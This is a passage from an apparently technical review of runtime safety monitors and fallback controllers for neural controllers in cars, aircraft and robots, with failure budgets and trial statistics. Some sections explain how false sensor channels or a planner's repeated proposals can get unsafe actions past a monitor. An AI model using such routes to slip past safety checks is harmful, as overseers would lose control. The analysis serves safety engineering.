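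Taking more measurements helps only slowly. For a standard type of sensor model with random noise, Wan and colleagues give an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If the limit is 0.1 for one image, it is 0.5 for 25 images. A camera that takes 25 images a second needs one second to collect them, and a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 m in that time. Glare that affects all 25 images in the same way would make the extra images even less useful. If the two states look identical apart from noise, δ stays at zero however many images the camera takes.

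Safe operation is still possible. Designers may be able to prove in advance that the dangerous state can't occur, for example because barriers keep crossing traffic off the road. The monitor can also limit the network to actions that are safe in both states, such as slowing down. If there are no such actions, the fallback controller has to take over and keep the car safe in either state. It can't steer around the truck if it depends on the same camera.

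Engineers can test whether a sensor is good enough by recording pairs of situations that look alike but require different actions, such as a clear lane and a blocked one, and training a program to tell them apart. Suppose that in new recordings the program classifies 99% of the clear lanes and 1% of the blocked ones as clear. Apart from sampling error, δ is then at least 0.98 for that pair of situations. A different type of sensor, such as radar, may raise δ much more than a better camera would. The test covers only the pairs that someone thought to include.

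### Random errors and false measurements

A failure budget can include a monitor with imperfect sensors if the monitor's errors are random and their rates are known. Kaczmarek takes this approach for the bound in *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026).

Errors with a shared cause tend to occur together. Suppose a monitor misses a dangerous state in 1% of checks and makes ten checks before it is too late. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses all ten is 10⁻²⁰. If low sun causes the misses and lasts for all ten checks, the probability is still 1%. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitor misses a whole episode, rather than how often it misses a single check.

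The bound in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* shows how much data this takes. The miss probability is at most the limit the designers chose, plus 1/(N + 1) for N calibration examples, plus a distance, of the same kind as δ, between the faults in the recordings and those in service. To support a miss probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the designers would need about 25,000 examples, even if the other two terms were zero. A distance of 0.01 alone would raise the bound above 1%.

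Other measurements are false because a sensor is stuck or somebody has tampered with it. Al-Eryani gives a condition for guaranteeing safety when up to q measurement channels may give any reading. Assume that there is no noise or delay and that the monitor switches only when the plant has left the trigger set. Such a monitor can guarantee safety if the remaining channels still determine the plant's state after any 2q channels are removed. Otherwise, no such monitor can guarantee safety, provided that the network can steer the plant into the states that the false measurements hide.

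The number is 2q because q false channels can fit one state of the plant while q correct ones fit another, so the monitor needs further channels to decide between them. For example, if two speedometers disagree and one of them may be false, a driver can tell which only by comparing them with a third.

Al-Eryani had attacks in mind, but the condition allows any false value, so it should cover accidental faults too. The condition is much harder to meet when one cause makes several sensors fail together. If ice blocks three identical sensors, q is 3, and the channels left after removing any six must still determine the state.

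Designers can make the condition easier to meet by adding trustworthy channels. Once these channels alone determine the state, any number of the others can be false. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, adding three counters that handsets could not influence raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six.

When the condition fails, the monitor can protect safety or availability, but not both. In one simulated attack, the measurements fitted both a safe state and a dangerous one. A monitor that assumed the safe state never switched, and the load deviation rose to more than 50 times the safe limit. Another monitor checked every state that fitted the measurements and switched as soon as any was outside the trigger set. It switched at step 13, and the deviation never exceeded 58% of the limit. However, with this second monitor, an attacker who can push the plant to the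 trigger threshold can force a handover at any time.

Engineers can calculate whether a sensor layout meets the condition, but the calculation needs a plant model. Al-Eryani found that an error of about 0.14% in a model fitted to data made a layout that tolerates one false channel appear to tolerate three. He therefore wants every such figure reported with the margin it assumes.

### A shared definition of "safe"

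Separate computers, models and sensors do not help if everyone starts from the same wrong requirement. Suppose that the requirements for a driverless car define an obstacle as anything taller than 30 cm, and that a person is lying in the road, 25 cm high. The mistake then passes through every part of the system:

- The training program never penalises the network for driving over something so low.
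- The certificate's unsafe states don't include hitting the person, so the proof succeeds.
- The recoverable region includes states in which the car is about to hit the person, so the monitor detects no demand.
- The fallback controller would not brake for the person either.
- Test engineers who use the same definition record a successful run.

All the proofs are correct, and the measured values of λ, m and b don't include the accident. It should be counted in κ, but is left out because nobody knows to include it.

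*SOTER* bases the monitor, the fallback controller and the rule for returning control on the same set of safe states. For collisions, this set is all the space that no obstacle occupies, so it includes a drone whose rotors are a few centimetres from someone's face. Wan and colleagues similarly assume a "contract", a function that labels every state as a violation or not. Their guarantee limits the probability of reaching a state labelled a violation, but the contract may label a dangerous state as acceptable.

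A poor definition can also make a system look better than it is. Al-Eryani compared several definitions of overload in a simulated network and found that the monitor could tolerate one false channel if every cell had to stay within its limit, but three if only the total traffic mattered. The total can look normal while one cell is overloaded and another is nearly idle. An operator who cares about individual cells but writes the requirement for the total would therefore report a higher tolerance while protecting those cells less.

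Another mistake, which Al-Eryani calls common, is to confuse the safe set with the recoverable region. A monitor that waits until the car is about to leave the safe set will always act too late.

Evidence about the requirement has to come from outside the design. People who did not write the requirements can draw up their own list of harms from accident reports, and test engineers can judge trials by injuries, damage and near misses instead of by the formal definition. Logs of seemingly normal operation are also worth reviewing, because the software will have recorded this kind of failure as normal. These checks cannot prove that the definition is complete.

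### Shared causes and the evidence against them

| Shared cause | How the parts fail together | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, memory or scheduling | The fallback controller acts late or not at all, even if the monitor is right | A proven limit on response time, confirmed while the neural software crashes or overloads the computer |
| Power supply or actuators | No controller can move the plant as it should | Separate supplies where possible, and tests of the fallback controller's strength against the worst disturbance |
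| Plant model | The network causes more demands while the monitor and the fallback controller act too late | Measurements of the real plant at its limits, a region that allows for the largest error, and a running test with a known detection time |
| Sensors that cannot distinguish two situations | The network and the monitor overlook the same danger | Recordings of similar-looking situations that show a δ close to 1, or a proof that the dangerous one cannot occur |
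| Several false measurements at once | The monitor accepts a safe explanation of a dangerous state | A calculation that the other channels still determine the state, with a margin for errors in the model |
| Definition of "safe" | Every part, and every test, accepts the same dangerous state | A separate list of harms from accident reports, and trials judged by actual harm |

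## Does the safety argument survive retraining or replacing the controller?

Car makers collect data from their fleets and use it to train the next version of the driving network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that this conflicts with established safety practice, which is to change a critical system as little as possible. Each new version voids the network's own certificate. Runtime assurance is attractive partly because the rest of the safety argument might stay valid, but that depends on whether developers needed the old network to collect their evidence about the monitor.

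### A bound that holds for every controller

Wan and colleagues prove that the safety argument can survive any replacement of the network if, at each step, the monitor computes the whole set of actions it would accept and ensures that the set contains only viable actions. An action is viable if it keeps the plant in the recoverable region. If the network's command isn't in the set, the fallback controller takes over.

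The proof considers the worst possible controller, one that knows the true state of the plant and picks a non-viable action whenever the set contains one. Even this controller can do harm only when the set is wrong, so the probability of a wrong set limits the risk from every other controller too. Over a whole mission, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

- Γ is the probability that the monitor is ever wrong about the plant's state. The monitor works with a range of possible states (for example, a speed of 19 to 21 m/s and an obstacle 58 to 62 m away), and Γ covers any moment in the mission when the true state is outside that range.
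- ε is the probability that, at one step, the monitor accepts an action that isn't viable for every state in the range. Σ means that these probabilities add up over all the steps.
- η is the probability that the design-time guarantee fails, for instance because the fallback controller can't stop the car from a state that the designers considered recoverable.

The middle term can grow quickly. A six-minute mission with 20 decisions a second has 7,200 steps, so an ε of one in a million adds 0.7%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that computes, without random sampling, whether an action is viable for every state in the range. Then ε is zero, and the remaining statistical risk comes from the state estimate.

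That estimate has to be right for every quantity the monitor tracks at the same time. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities and each has a 95% chance of being within its range, all 13 are within range only 51% of the time, assuming independent errors. The value of Γ must also hold for every controller, so developers who calibrate the estimate on recorded runs of one network can't assume that it holds for the next.

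The theorem also requires that no command bypass the monitor. A direct connection from the network to the brakes would break this condition, and so would a rule that skips the check when the network's confidence score is high, because a bad network's score might always be high. The monitor may safely use the network's output to remove actions from the set, but not to add any that it hasn't certified. The theorem covers a single monitor on the path to the actuators. Wan and colleagues say the calculation would have to be redone for several monitors on separate paths.

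If these conditions hold, retraining the network changes none of the three terms, so the bound stays the same even if the new network is worse.

A better network doesn't improve the bound either, which makes the failure budget harder to meet. The worked budget of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour allows 10⁻⁸ per six-minute mission, and Γ, Σε and η have to fit within that by themselves. In the event tree, a network certified at 0.9999 allowed the monitor to miss one demand in 25,000. Without credit for the network, the monitor may be wrong about the state in at most one mission in 100 million.

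### Testing one proposal at a time

Many monitors test each proposed action separately. Suppose such a test accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the planner proposes another action whenever the monitor rejects one. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that one of them gets through after k tries is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for ten tries and 0.92 for fifty. The planner doesn't have to be malicious. Modern planners often generate many candidates and use the first one that passes.

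The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the test is either wrong about all the candidates or right about all of them, the probability stays at 5%. If it is never wrong about more than one of them, the probability reaches 50% after ten candidates and 100% after twenty.

Designers can correct for this by dividing the permitted error by the number of tries. To keep the total at 5% over 50 tries, the test can accept an unsafe action only 0.1% of the time. But then the evidence depends on the planner again, because a new version that makes 500 tries would need a test ten times stricter.

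### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether training a network can make an unchanged monitor less effective. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they trained a network to drive from sensor data and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was conventional software that triggered emergency braking based on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The network used different sensors, as good practice recommends.

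Each of the five versions drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations at each level. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every run with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising.

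They measured the crash rate without the monitor, the share of those crashes that the monitor prevented, which they call its coverage, and the crash rate that remained. In the failure budget, one minus the coverage is roughly m + b. The table gives averages over the four traffic levels.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
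| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The monitor helped every version. The fifth version crashed 31% less often than the second when each drove alone, but 13% more often when each drove with the monitor. The reversal was largest with twice the usual number of vehicles, where the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor. A developer who reused the coverage measured at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth version with the monitor, 39% below the true figure.

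If training had only eliminated crashes that the monitor could prevent anyway, coverage would have fallen but the car would have been no less safe. Since the final crash rate went up, the fifth version must also have crashed more often in ways that the monitor couldn't prevent.

The study followed only one training run of a crude driver that, at its best, still crashed about every 2.4 km. In the lightest traffic, the difference between the second and fifth versions (0.120 against 0.125 crashes per km) was small enough to be chance. The monitor couldn't cause accidents in this set-up, whereas real emergency braking can. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common, and call for repeats with better-trained networks.

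Later work describes ways to repeat the same check after an update. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends evaluating a monitor within the system that uses it. It describes driving simulations in which Stocco and colleagues run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. It also describes three measures by Guerin and colleagues: the safety the monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost.

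### Which evidence expires?

The theorem and the simulation are compatible because they concern different quantities. Wan and colleagues bound the monitor's error for any controller behavior. Coverage and the miss probability m are averages over the demands that one particular network causes.

Suppose a monitor misses one in 100,000 easy demands, such as a stopped car in clear light, and one in 1,000 hard ones, such as a pale truck in glare. The old network causes 1,000 demands per million hours, of which 30 are hard. The monitor's average miss rate, m, is then just under 4 × 10⁻⁵, the limit in the worked budget for a network certified at 0.9999. Suppose also that retraining could have either of two results. Both eliminate nine tenths of the easy demands, but the second also doubles the hard ones.

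| Per million hours | Old network | Retrained, same hard demands | Retrained, twice the hard demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy demands | 970 | 97 | 97 |
| Hard demands | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Missed demands predicted from the old m | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Missed demands in fact | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

The monitor is unchanged in both cases. In the first, the car is about a fifth safer, though a calculation using the old m would make it eight times safer. In the second, the network causes 84% fewer demands, but missed demands rise by half and exceed their share of the budget (0.04 per million hours).

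A developer could avoid measuring m again by using the monitor's worst miss rate, one in 1,000, for every demand. That rate remains valid after retraining as long as no network can cause a kind of demand that the monitor misses more often. But with m = 10⁻³, the budget allows only 40 demands per million hours, so neither retrained network would qualify, even though the first actually meets the budget.

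A proof that the fallback controller can recover from every state in a region remains valid whichever network is in use. Littlewood and Rushby's probability that a monitor is imperfect also remains valid if it covers every demand that any network could cause. But developers have to re-establish the demand rate λ and the rate of needless switches φ for each new network. A measured value of b is also out of date if the new network hands over control in more difficult states.

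### Training with the override switched on

Terrosi and colleagues also asked whether using the monitor's alerts in training would worsen the loss of coverage. Experiments on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, address a related problem. Developers often leave the override active during training to protect the machine, and the network may learn to rely on it.

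Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 networks for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They compared four kinds of override with none and varied whether the network received a penalty for unsafe behaviour or learned from the corrected command. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds and tested every finished network 100 times, both with and without the override. They conclude that training with an override always carries a risk that the network will come to depend on it. They also found that a well-designed reward is essential, since training does little to discourage overrides that don't reduce the reward.

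A strong penalty for overrides can give much better results. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained networks to stabilise simulated plants, including a pendulum and a small drone. The networks chose both the command and how long to wait before the next one. Each override reduced the reward by 100 points, and the network's input showed whether the override had just been active. With one training algorithm, the trained networks triggered no overrides in their test episodes. With another, the pendulum network either chose the shortest possible wait or repeatedly triggered the override. Rewarding long waits too strongly could also lead to sustained overrides. A penalty alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to work without the override.

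Training has drawbacks both with and without an override (a shield). *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a network trained without a shield in a simulated grid world with lava earned a reasonable reward but kept making unsafe moves throughout training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a shielded network never experiences some parts of the state space, and suggests lifting the shield gradually as the network becomes safer.

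*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that a network trained behind a safety filter, without any information about the filter, can eventually perform as well as one whose training accounts for the safety limits. But this result is for the network and filter together, so the network may still regularly propose unsafe actions as long as the filter always corrects them. These proposals do no harm if the filter is perfect, but in a failure budget they raise λ.

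Training can also make the network depend on a particular monitor. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. A stricter replacement filter may override the same network more often. Engineers therefore need to test the demand rate after changing either the network or the filter. The direct way to measure it is to run the network in simulation with the override switched off, as Hamilton and colleagues did. Switching it off matters because, in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiments, networks trained on the fallback controller's substituted commands looked safe only while a monitor was correcting them.

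### Letting the safety layer use the network

So far, the monitor has been independent of the network because it doesn't use the network's estimates of the world. This can make it needlessly cautious. For example, a lidar detector that can't locate the lanes may stop the car for a vehicle parked beside the car's lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose letting the safety layer, which contains the monitor and the fallback controller, use some of the network's outputs.

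Their design extends Perception Simplex, in which a verified lidar detector stops the car when the neural obstacle detector misses something. They divide the other neural functions into three classes according to how information flows between them and that obstacle detector:

- An independent function neither feeds the obstacle detector nor uses its output. Lane detection is their example. The safety layer may use it.
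- An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector, as image preprocessing might. The safety layer may not use it, because one fault could then mislead both the neural detector and the detector that checks it.
- A downstream function uses the obstacle detector's output, as a route planner does. Bansal and colleagues exclude these functions too, because the connection would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

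The safety layer uses the lane estimate to decide how to respond to obstacles. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues prove that if the neural obstacle detector fails but lane detection is correct, the car is as safe as under Perception Simplex. The proof assumes that information flows in only one direction, and the implementation also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

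When the safety layer rejects an action, it also sends information back to the network about which limits the action would break. The network then proposes another action, and the safety layer overrides it only if that proposal fails as well. The retry doesn't increase the risk because the proof assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe action. If the check were wrong 5% of the time, the retry would create another chance for an unsafe action to be accepted.

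Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane estimates in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight without traffic. They made the network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each situation, ending a run if emergency braking stopped the car.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
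| Network alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Completed all 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no runs completed | No collisions, 1 run completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no runs completed | No collisions, 7 runs completed |

The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds with the network alone. The requests for a second proposal were tested in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The two links have not yet been tested together in one driving system.

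This is a useful reduction in needless stops, but the tests always supplied correct lane estimates. The main danger is that a wrong estimate places an obstacle in the next lane when it is in front of the car. If the neural obstacle detector misses it too, the safety layer may only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues' formulas show the added risk. Suppose both neural functions have failed. If a lane fault alone leads to an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle would do so 90% of the time without a safety layer, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time, the probability of an accident is 20% under Perception Simplex, 56% under Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no safety layer.

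They consider this case outside the guarantee of both designs and argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway. That is reasonable for a conditional guarantee, but a failure budget must include the accident whichever parts caused it. If a lane error hides one in 1,000 missed obstacles from the safety layer, m is at least 10⁻³, 25 times the limit for the network certified at 0.9999.

"Independent" is also a weaker condition here than in probability theory. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both use the same camera and low sun could make them fail together. In a single end-to-end network, the two outputs probably also share many layers. A fault in a shared layer could then reach the safety layer through the lane estimate. Upstream functions are ruled out because they create the same kind of path.

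Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, citing ISO 26262 and DO-178C, that safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable neural outputs. Their results make a good case for exceptions where the safety layer can check the output by other means, for example by comparing the lane estimate with a surveyed map. Without such a check, the prohibition seems justified, because retraining the lane detector would also change the safety layer, and developers could no longer replace the network without repeating the safety argument. They could avoid repeating it by using neural outputs only to make the safety layer more cautious, for example by braking for an obstacle that the lidar detector missed, but this wouldn't prevent the needless stops that Synergistic Simplex was designed to reduce.

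## What have trials shown, and how small a failure rate can they support?

Only trials can reveal what a plant model leaves out, but it takes a very large number of them to support a small failure rate. Suppose a monitor has handled n independent demands without a miss. If its true miss probability is m, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−mn). This chance falls to 5% when mn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and a higher m would make the clean record less likely still. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

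m ≤ 3/n.

The worked budget required m ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the network certified at 0.9999. Demonstrating this takes 75,000 demands without a miss. That network causes about one demand every thousand hours, so the test would take 75 million hours of driving, or about two years for a fleet of 10,000 cars each driving ten hours a day. If there is a single miss, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 and the engineers need about 119,000 demands. If they change the monitor, they have to restart the count.

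The wait would be just as long with a worse network. The network certified at 0.99 causes demands a hundred times as often, but m must then be a hundred times lower to meet the budget, so the total is again 75 million hours. The demand rate cancels out, and the hours needed are 3 divided by the accident rate allowed for missed demands, 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing the whole system against its total budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take only 30 million accident-free hours, so dividing the budget among the parts saves no testing time if engineers wait for demands to arise by themselves.

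The table applies the same formula to every figure in that budget.

| Figure | Limit | Clean record needed | Operating hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rate λ | 0.001 per hour | 3,000 hours without a demand | 3,000 |
| Needless switches φ | 0.01 per hour | 300 hours without a needless switch | 300 |
| Miss probability m | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 75,000 demands | 75 million |
| Fallback failure probability b | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 825,000 handovers | 75 million |
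| Bypass rate κ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 150 million hours without a bypass | 150 million |

An ordinary test programme can measure λ and φ, although it needs more hours than this if the true rates are close to the limits. Operating experience accumulates far too slowly to measure the other three figures.

### Creating demands on purpose

Engineers can measure m and b faster by creating demands, either in a simulator or by steering a real machine towards danger. At one demand a minute, 75,000 demands take 1,250 hours. This approach assumes the artificial demands are as hard as the real ones.

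The monitor in the retraining example misses one easy demand in 100,000 and one hard demand in 1,000. In service, 3% of demands are hard, so m is 4 × 10⁻⁵. If only 0.3% of the test demands are hard, the measured m will be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, a third of the true figure. Engineers can avoid this error by testing hard demands separately, but they still need service records to know how common those demands are.

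The demands also have to be independent. If a test team makes 75,000 small variations of ten scenarios, the monitor may get all the variations of one scenario right or wrong together, and the effective n is then much closer to ten. The team also can't create demands from a shared cause that nobody has thought of, so this method provides little evidence about κ.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

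Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has carried a form of runtime assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The unassured controller is the pilot, so these results don't show how often a neural controller would cause demands. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a demand that arose when a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre.

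The software continuously predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares it with a terrain map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it acts when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The delay is deliberate, because pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too early. An unconscious pilot could not respond to any warning. The Air Force had already put six warning systems on the F-16, and Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

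The designers therefore ranked avoiding needless switches above avoiding crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Test pilots helped define what counted as impeding by flying towards terrain, pulling up when they felt they had to, and rating their anxiety. The nuisance budget is the time between the moment a pilot felt the need to pull up and the last moment when pulling up would still clear the ground. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted the system.

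Flight tests measured b by creating demands. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL Concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Flight Testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in just over 141 flight hours, about 11 an hour. If all of them succeeded, b is at most 0.2% for dives like those in the tests. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the Warfighter Safe* reports more than 2,000 recoveries for a 2010 project, which may include the same ones. It also reports that engineers have since adjusted the trajectory predictions, the recoveries and the altitude buffers. Strictly, the earlier recoveries count as evidence for the new version only if those changes could not have made it worse.

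The service record is impressive but short. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional Report Commends AFRL for Life-Saving Collision Avoidance Technology* counts ten aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, cite a 2021 report that no aircraft with the system had flown into the ground under control. Ten rescues without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that the system fails when needed. (The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3/n for so few cases.)

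The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues say more cautiously that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. The service record is consistent with 98%, but confirming that rate would take about 150 consecutive rescues. Even if it were confirmed, the failure probability would be 2%, hundreds of times the limit on m in the worked budget.

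It isn't always clear what counts as a rescue, either. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's software with three rescues, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. With so few events, two disputed cases make a large difference to the count.

One informal figure for needless switches comes from a former member of an Air Force test squadron, who told Fighter Sweep that the squadron had three needless pull-ups in 1,000 flight hours. That is 0.003 per hour, with an upper bound of about 0.008. This would meet the 0.01 in the worked budget, but a remembered figure from one squadron is weak evidence.

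### The same idea in a light aircraft

In FAA-sponsored work, Hook and colleagues tested a NASA version of the system for the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft, and measured the system's two kinds of error separately. The design follows the architecture in F3269, but again the unassured controller was not neural. In the crash tests it was a conventional autopilot set to fly towards the ground, and the fallback was a recovery autopilot that the team had built and tested in simulation.

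They simulated 64,493 flights over southern California with random positions, speeds, bank angles and winds. The system activated in 49,804 of them, and the aircraft still hit the ground in 771 of those, so b was about 1.5%. Most of these crashes happened over mountains, where the aircraft climbs poorly and the ground rises steeply.

In one further flight the system should have activated but didn't, and the aircraft crashed. The researchers discarded this flight because the simulation had started the aircraft very close to the terrain, and they reported a miss rate of 0.00%. Leaving it out may be fair, but doing so lowers the upper bound on m. If every activation was a response to a real demand, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵ without the discarded flight and 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ with it. Both exceed the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁵, even after tens of thousands of demands. Some of the activations were probably needless,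 because most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer. Excluding those activations would raise both bounds.

The value of b depends heavily on which demands the simulation happened to produce.

| Recovery chosen | Activations | Crashes after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 1.21% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 2.34% |
| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 3.38% |

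Right turns made up 84% of the recoveries. If left and right turns had been equally common, b would have been about 2.3% instead of 1.5% with the same software. Hook and colleagues chose the ranges of speed, bank and wind for practical reasons, so the 1.5% failure rate applies to their mix of flights, not to the dangers that Cessna pilots actually meet.

To measure needless switches, the researchers replayed real Cessna flights, recorded from the position reports that aircraft broadcast, and checked when the system would have taken over. The March 2021 recordings covered about 930 flight hours, during which the system would have activated 1,819 times, or about twice per hour. This is about 200 times the rate in the worked budget and several hundred times the rate the F-16 squadron remembered. A third of the flights would have had at least one activation. The estimate is rough because the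 recordings don't include wind or bank angle and some of the altitudes were wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain a factor of 200.

Many of the activations came near runways, where a normal landing looks much like an impending crash. The system already ignored dangers inside rectangles drawn around known runways, and without this rule there would have been 3,482 activations. The rule also makes the system miss any real danger inside a rectangle. The crash simulations did not measure how often this would happen in normal flying, because they started from random points over mostly open country.

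### Neural controllers on a runway, a pendulum and a rover

Trials with neural networks are much smaller. He and Schumann study a drone that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator (*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*). A network estimates from camera images how far the drone is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers. A monitor based on F3269 checks safety and performance rules. If the active network breaks one, the monitor can switch to a second network that does better in those conditions, or to an assured fallback if neither network is good enough.

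Each simulated run takes about three minutes in real time, so 75,000 runs on one computer would take about five months. To make better use of the time, He and Schumann use a program that chooses each new test near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This is a good way to find failures and to decide where the monitor should switch. But the share of these tests that fail is not an estimate of λ, because the program picks difficult conditions far more often than they would occur on a runway. To turn the results into a rate, engineers would have to weight each condition by how common it is.

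Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex with neural controllers on two real machines. The first was an inverted pendulum with a conventional fallback controller. They computed its recoverable region, then varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable states at the region's edge, though they note that such sampling is not an absolute guarantee. Their monitor checked only the current state, not the predicted next one, so the induction proof for Simplex does not strictly apply. They omitted the prediction because processor time was limited and the region was a conservative estimate, and they report that this caused no problems in their experiments.

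Their timing measurements show that a test with no overruns can still allow many per hour when the control cycle is short. In 10,000 measurements, the longest delay between sending the state to the network and using its command was 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond cycle. This puts the upper bound on the overrun rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ per cycle. The controller runs 900,000 cycles an hour, so the bound allows up to 270 overruns an hour, though the true rate may be far lower. An overrun would not make the pendulum fall, because the monitor also checks for late commands and can switch to the fallback controller, but each such switch would count towards φ.

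The second machine was a small rover whose network steered it along a corridor using laser distance measurements. In its simpler fallback, the safety software limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s as it neared an obstacle, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, so the fallback was tested but not proven.

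The rover drove at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s and stopped short of it. When a cardboard box was thrown in front of it, it triggered a stop within a tenth of a second of detecting the box. When the network's speed commands were doubled to imitate an attack, the rover still finished the course, although the safety software had to slow it down several times. The side zones were kept small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. These sample runs show that the mechanism works on real hardware in the situations tested. They don't give m or b, because calculating a rate requires a count of comparable demands.

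Jäger and colleagues tested a wheeled robot that stayed within its limit in all 70 interventions with the longest look-ahead, but a trial of this size can show only that b is no more than about 4%.

### Does acting on an alarm help?

A monitor that predicts failures well may still make matters worse if its alarms come too late or interrupt a network that would have succeeded. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

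The researchers had the simulator save its complete state every few steps so they could find out what the network would have done if it had kept control. They could then rerun the simulation several times from any saved state, letting the network continue in some runs and using a different response in others. They did this 128,340 times, starting from 1,562 attempts, of which 262 had failed.

One response was a fixed, unverified script in which the arm freezes, lets go of the object if necessary and backs away before the network resumes. One of the models had failed 66 attempts at a set of modified tasks. In only 14 of those attempts was there a saved state from which letting the network continue gave at least an even chance of success. Adding the script as a second option raised the number to 34. But when the researchers weakened the network by adding noise to its movements, the script did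 worse than continuing. In one set of 87 failures, continuing could recover 51 and the script only 41.

The other response was to stop and start again. For this response, the researchers compared costs, counting a reset as 1 and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. They set each monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, then tested it on new attempts. The table shows three of the monitors, the first two with one model and the third with the other.

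| What the monitor uses | False alarms on new attempts | Extra cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the arm last made progress | 7.25% | 0.08 resets |
| The network's internal signals | 26.5% | 0.50 resets |
| Disagreement between repeated outputs of the network | 2.3% | 0.02 resets |

The second monitor raised more than five times as many false alarms as intended. It ranked attempts well by how likely they were to fail, but the threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of data gave a much higher rate on tasks the monitor had not seen. A designer who used the 5% target as the monitor's false-alarm rate would have underestimated needless switches by the same factor.

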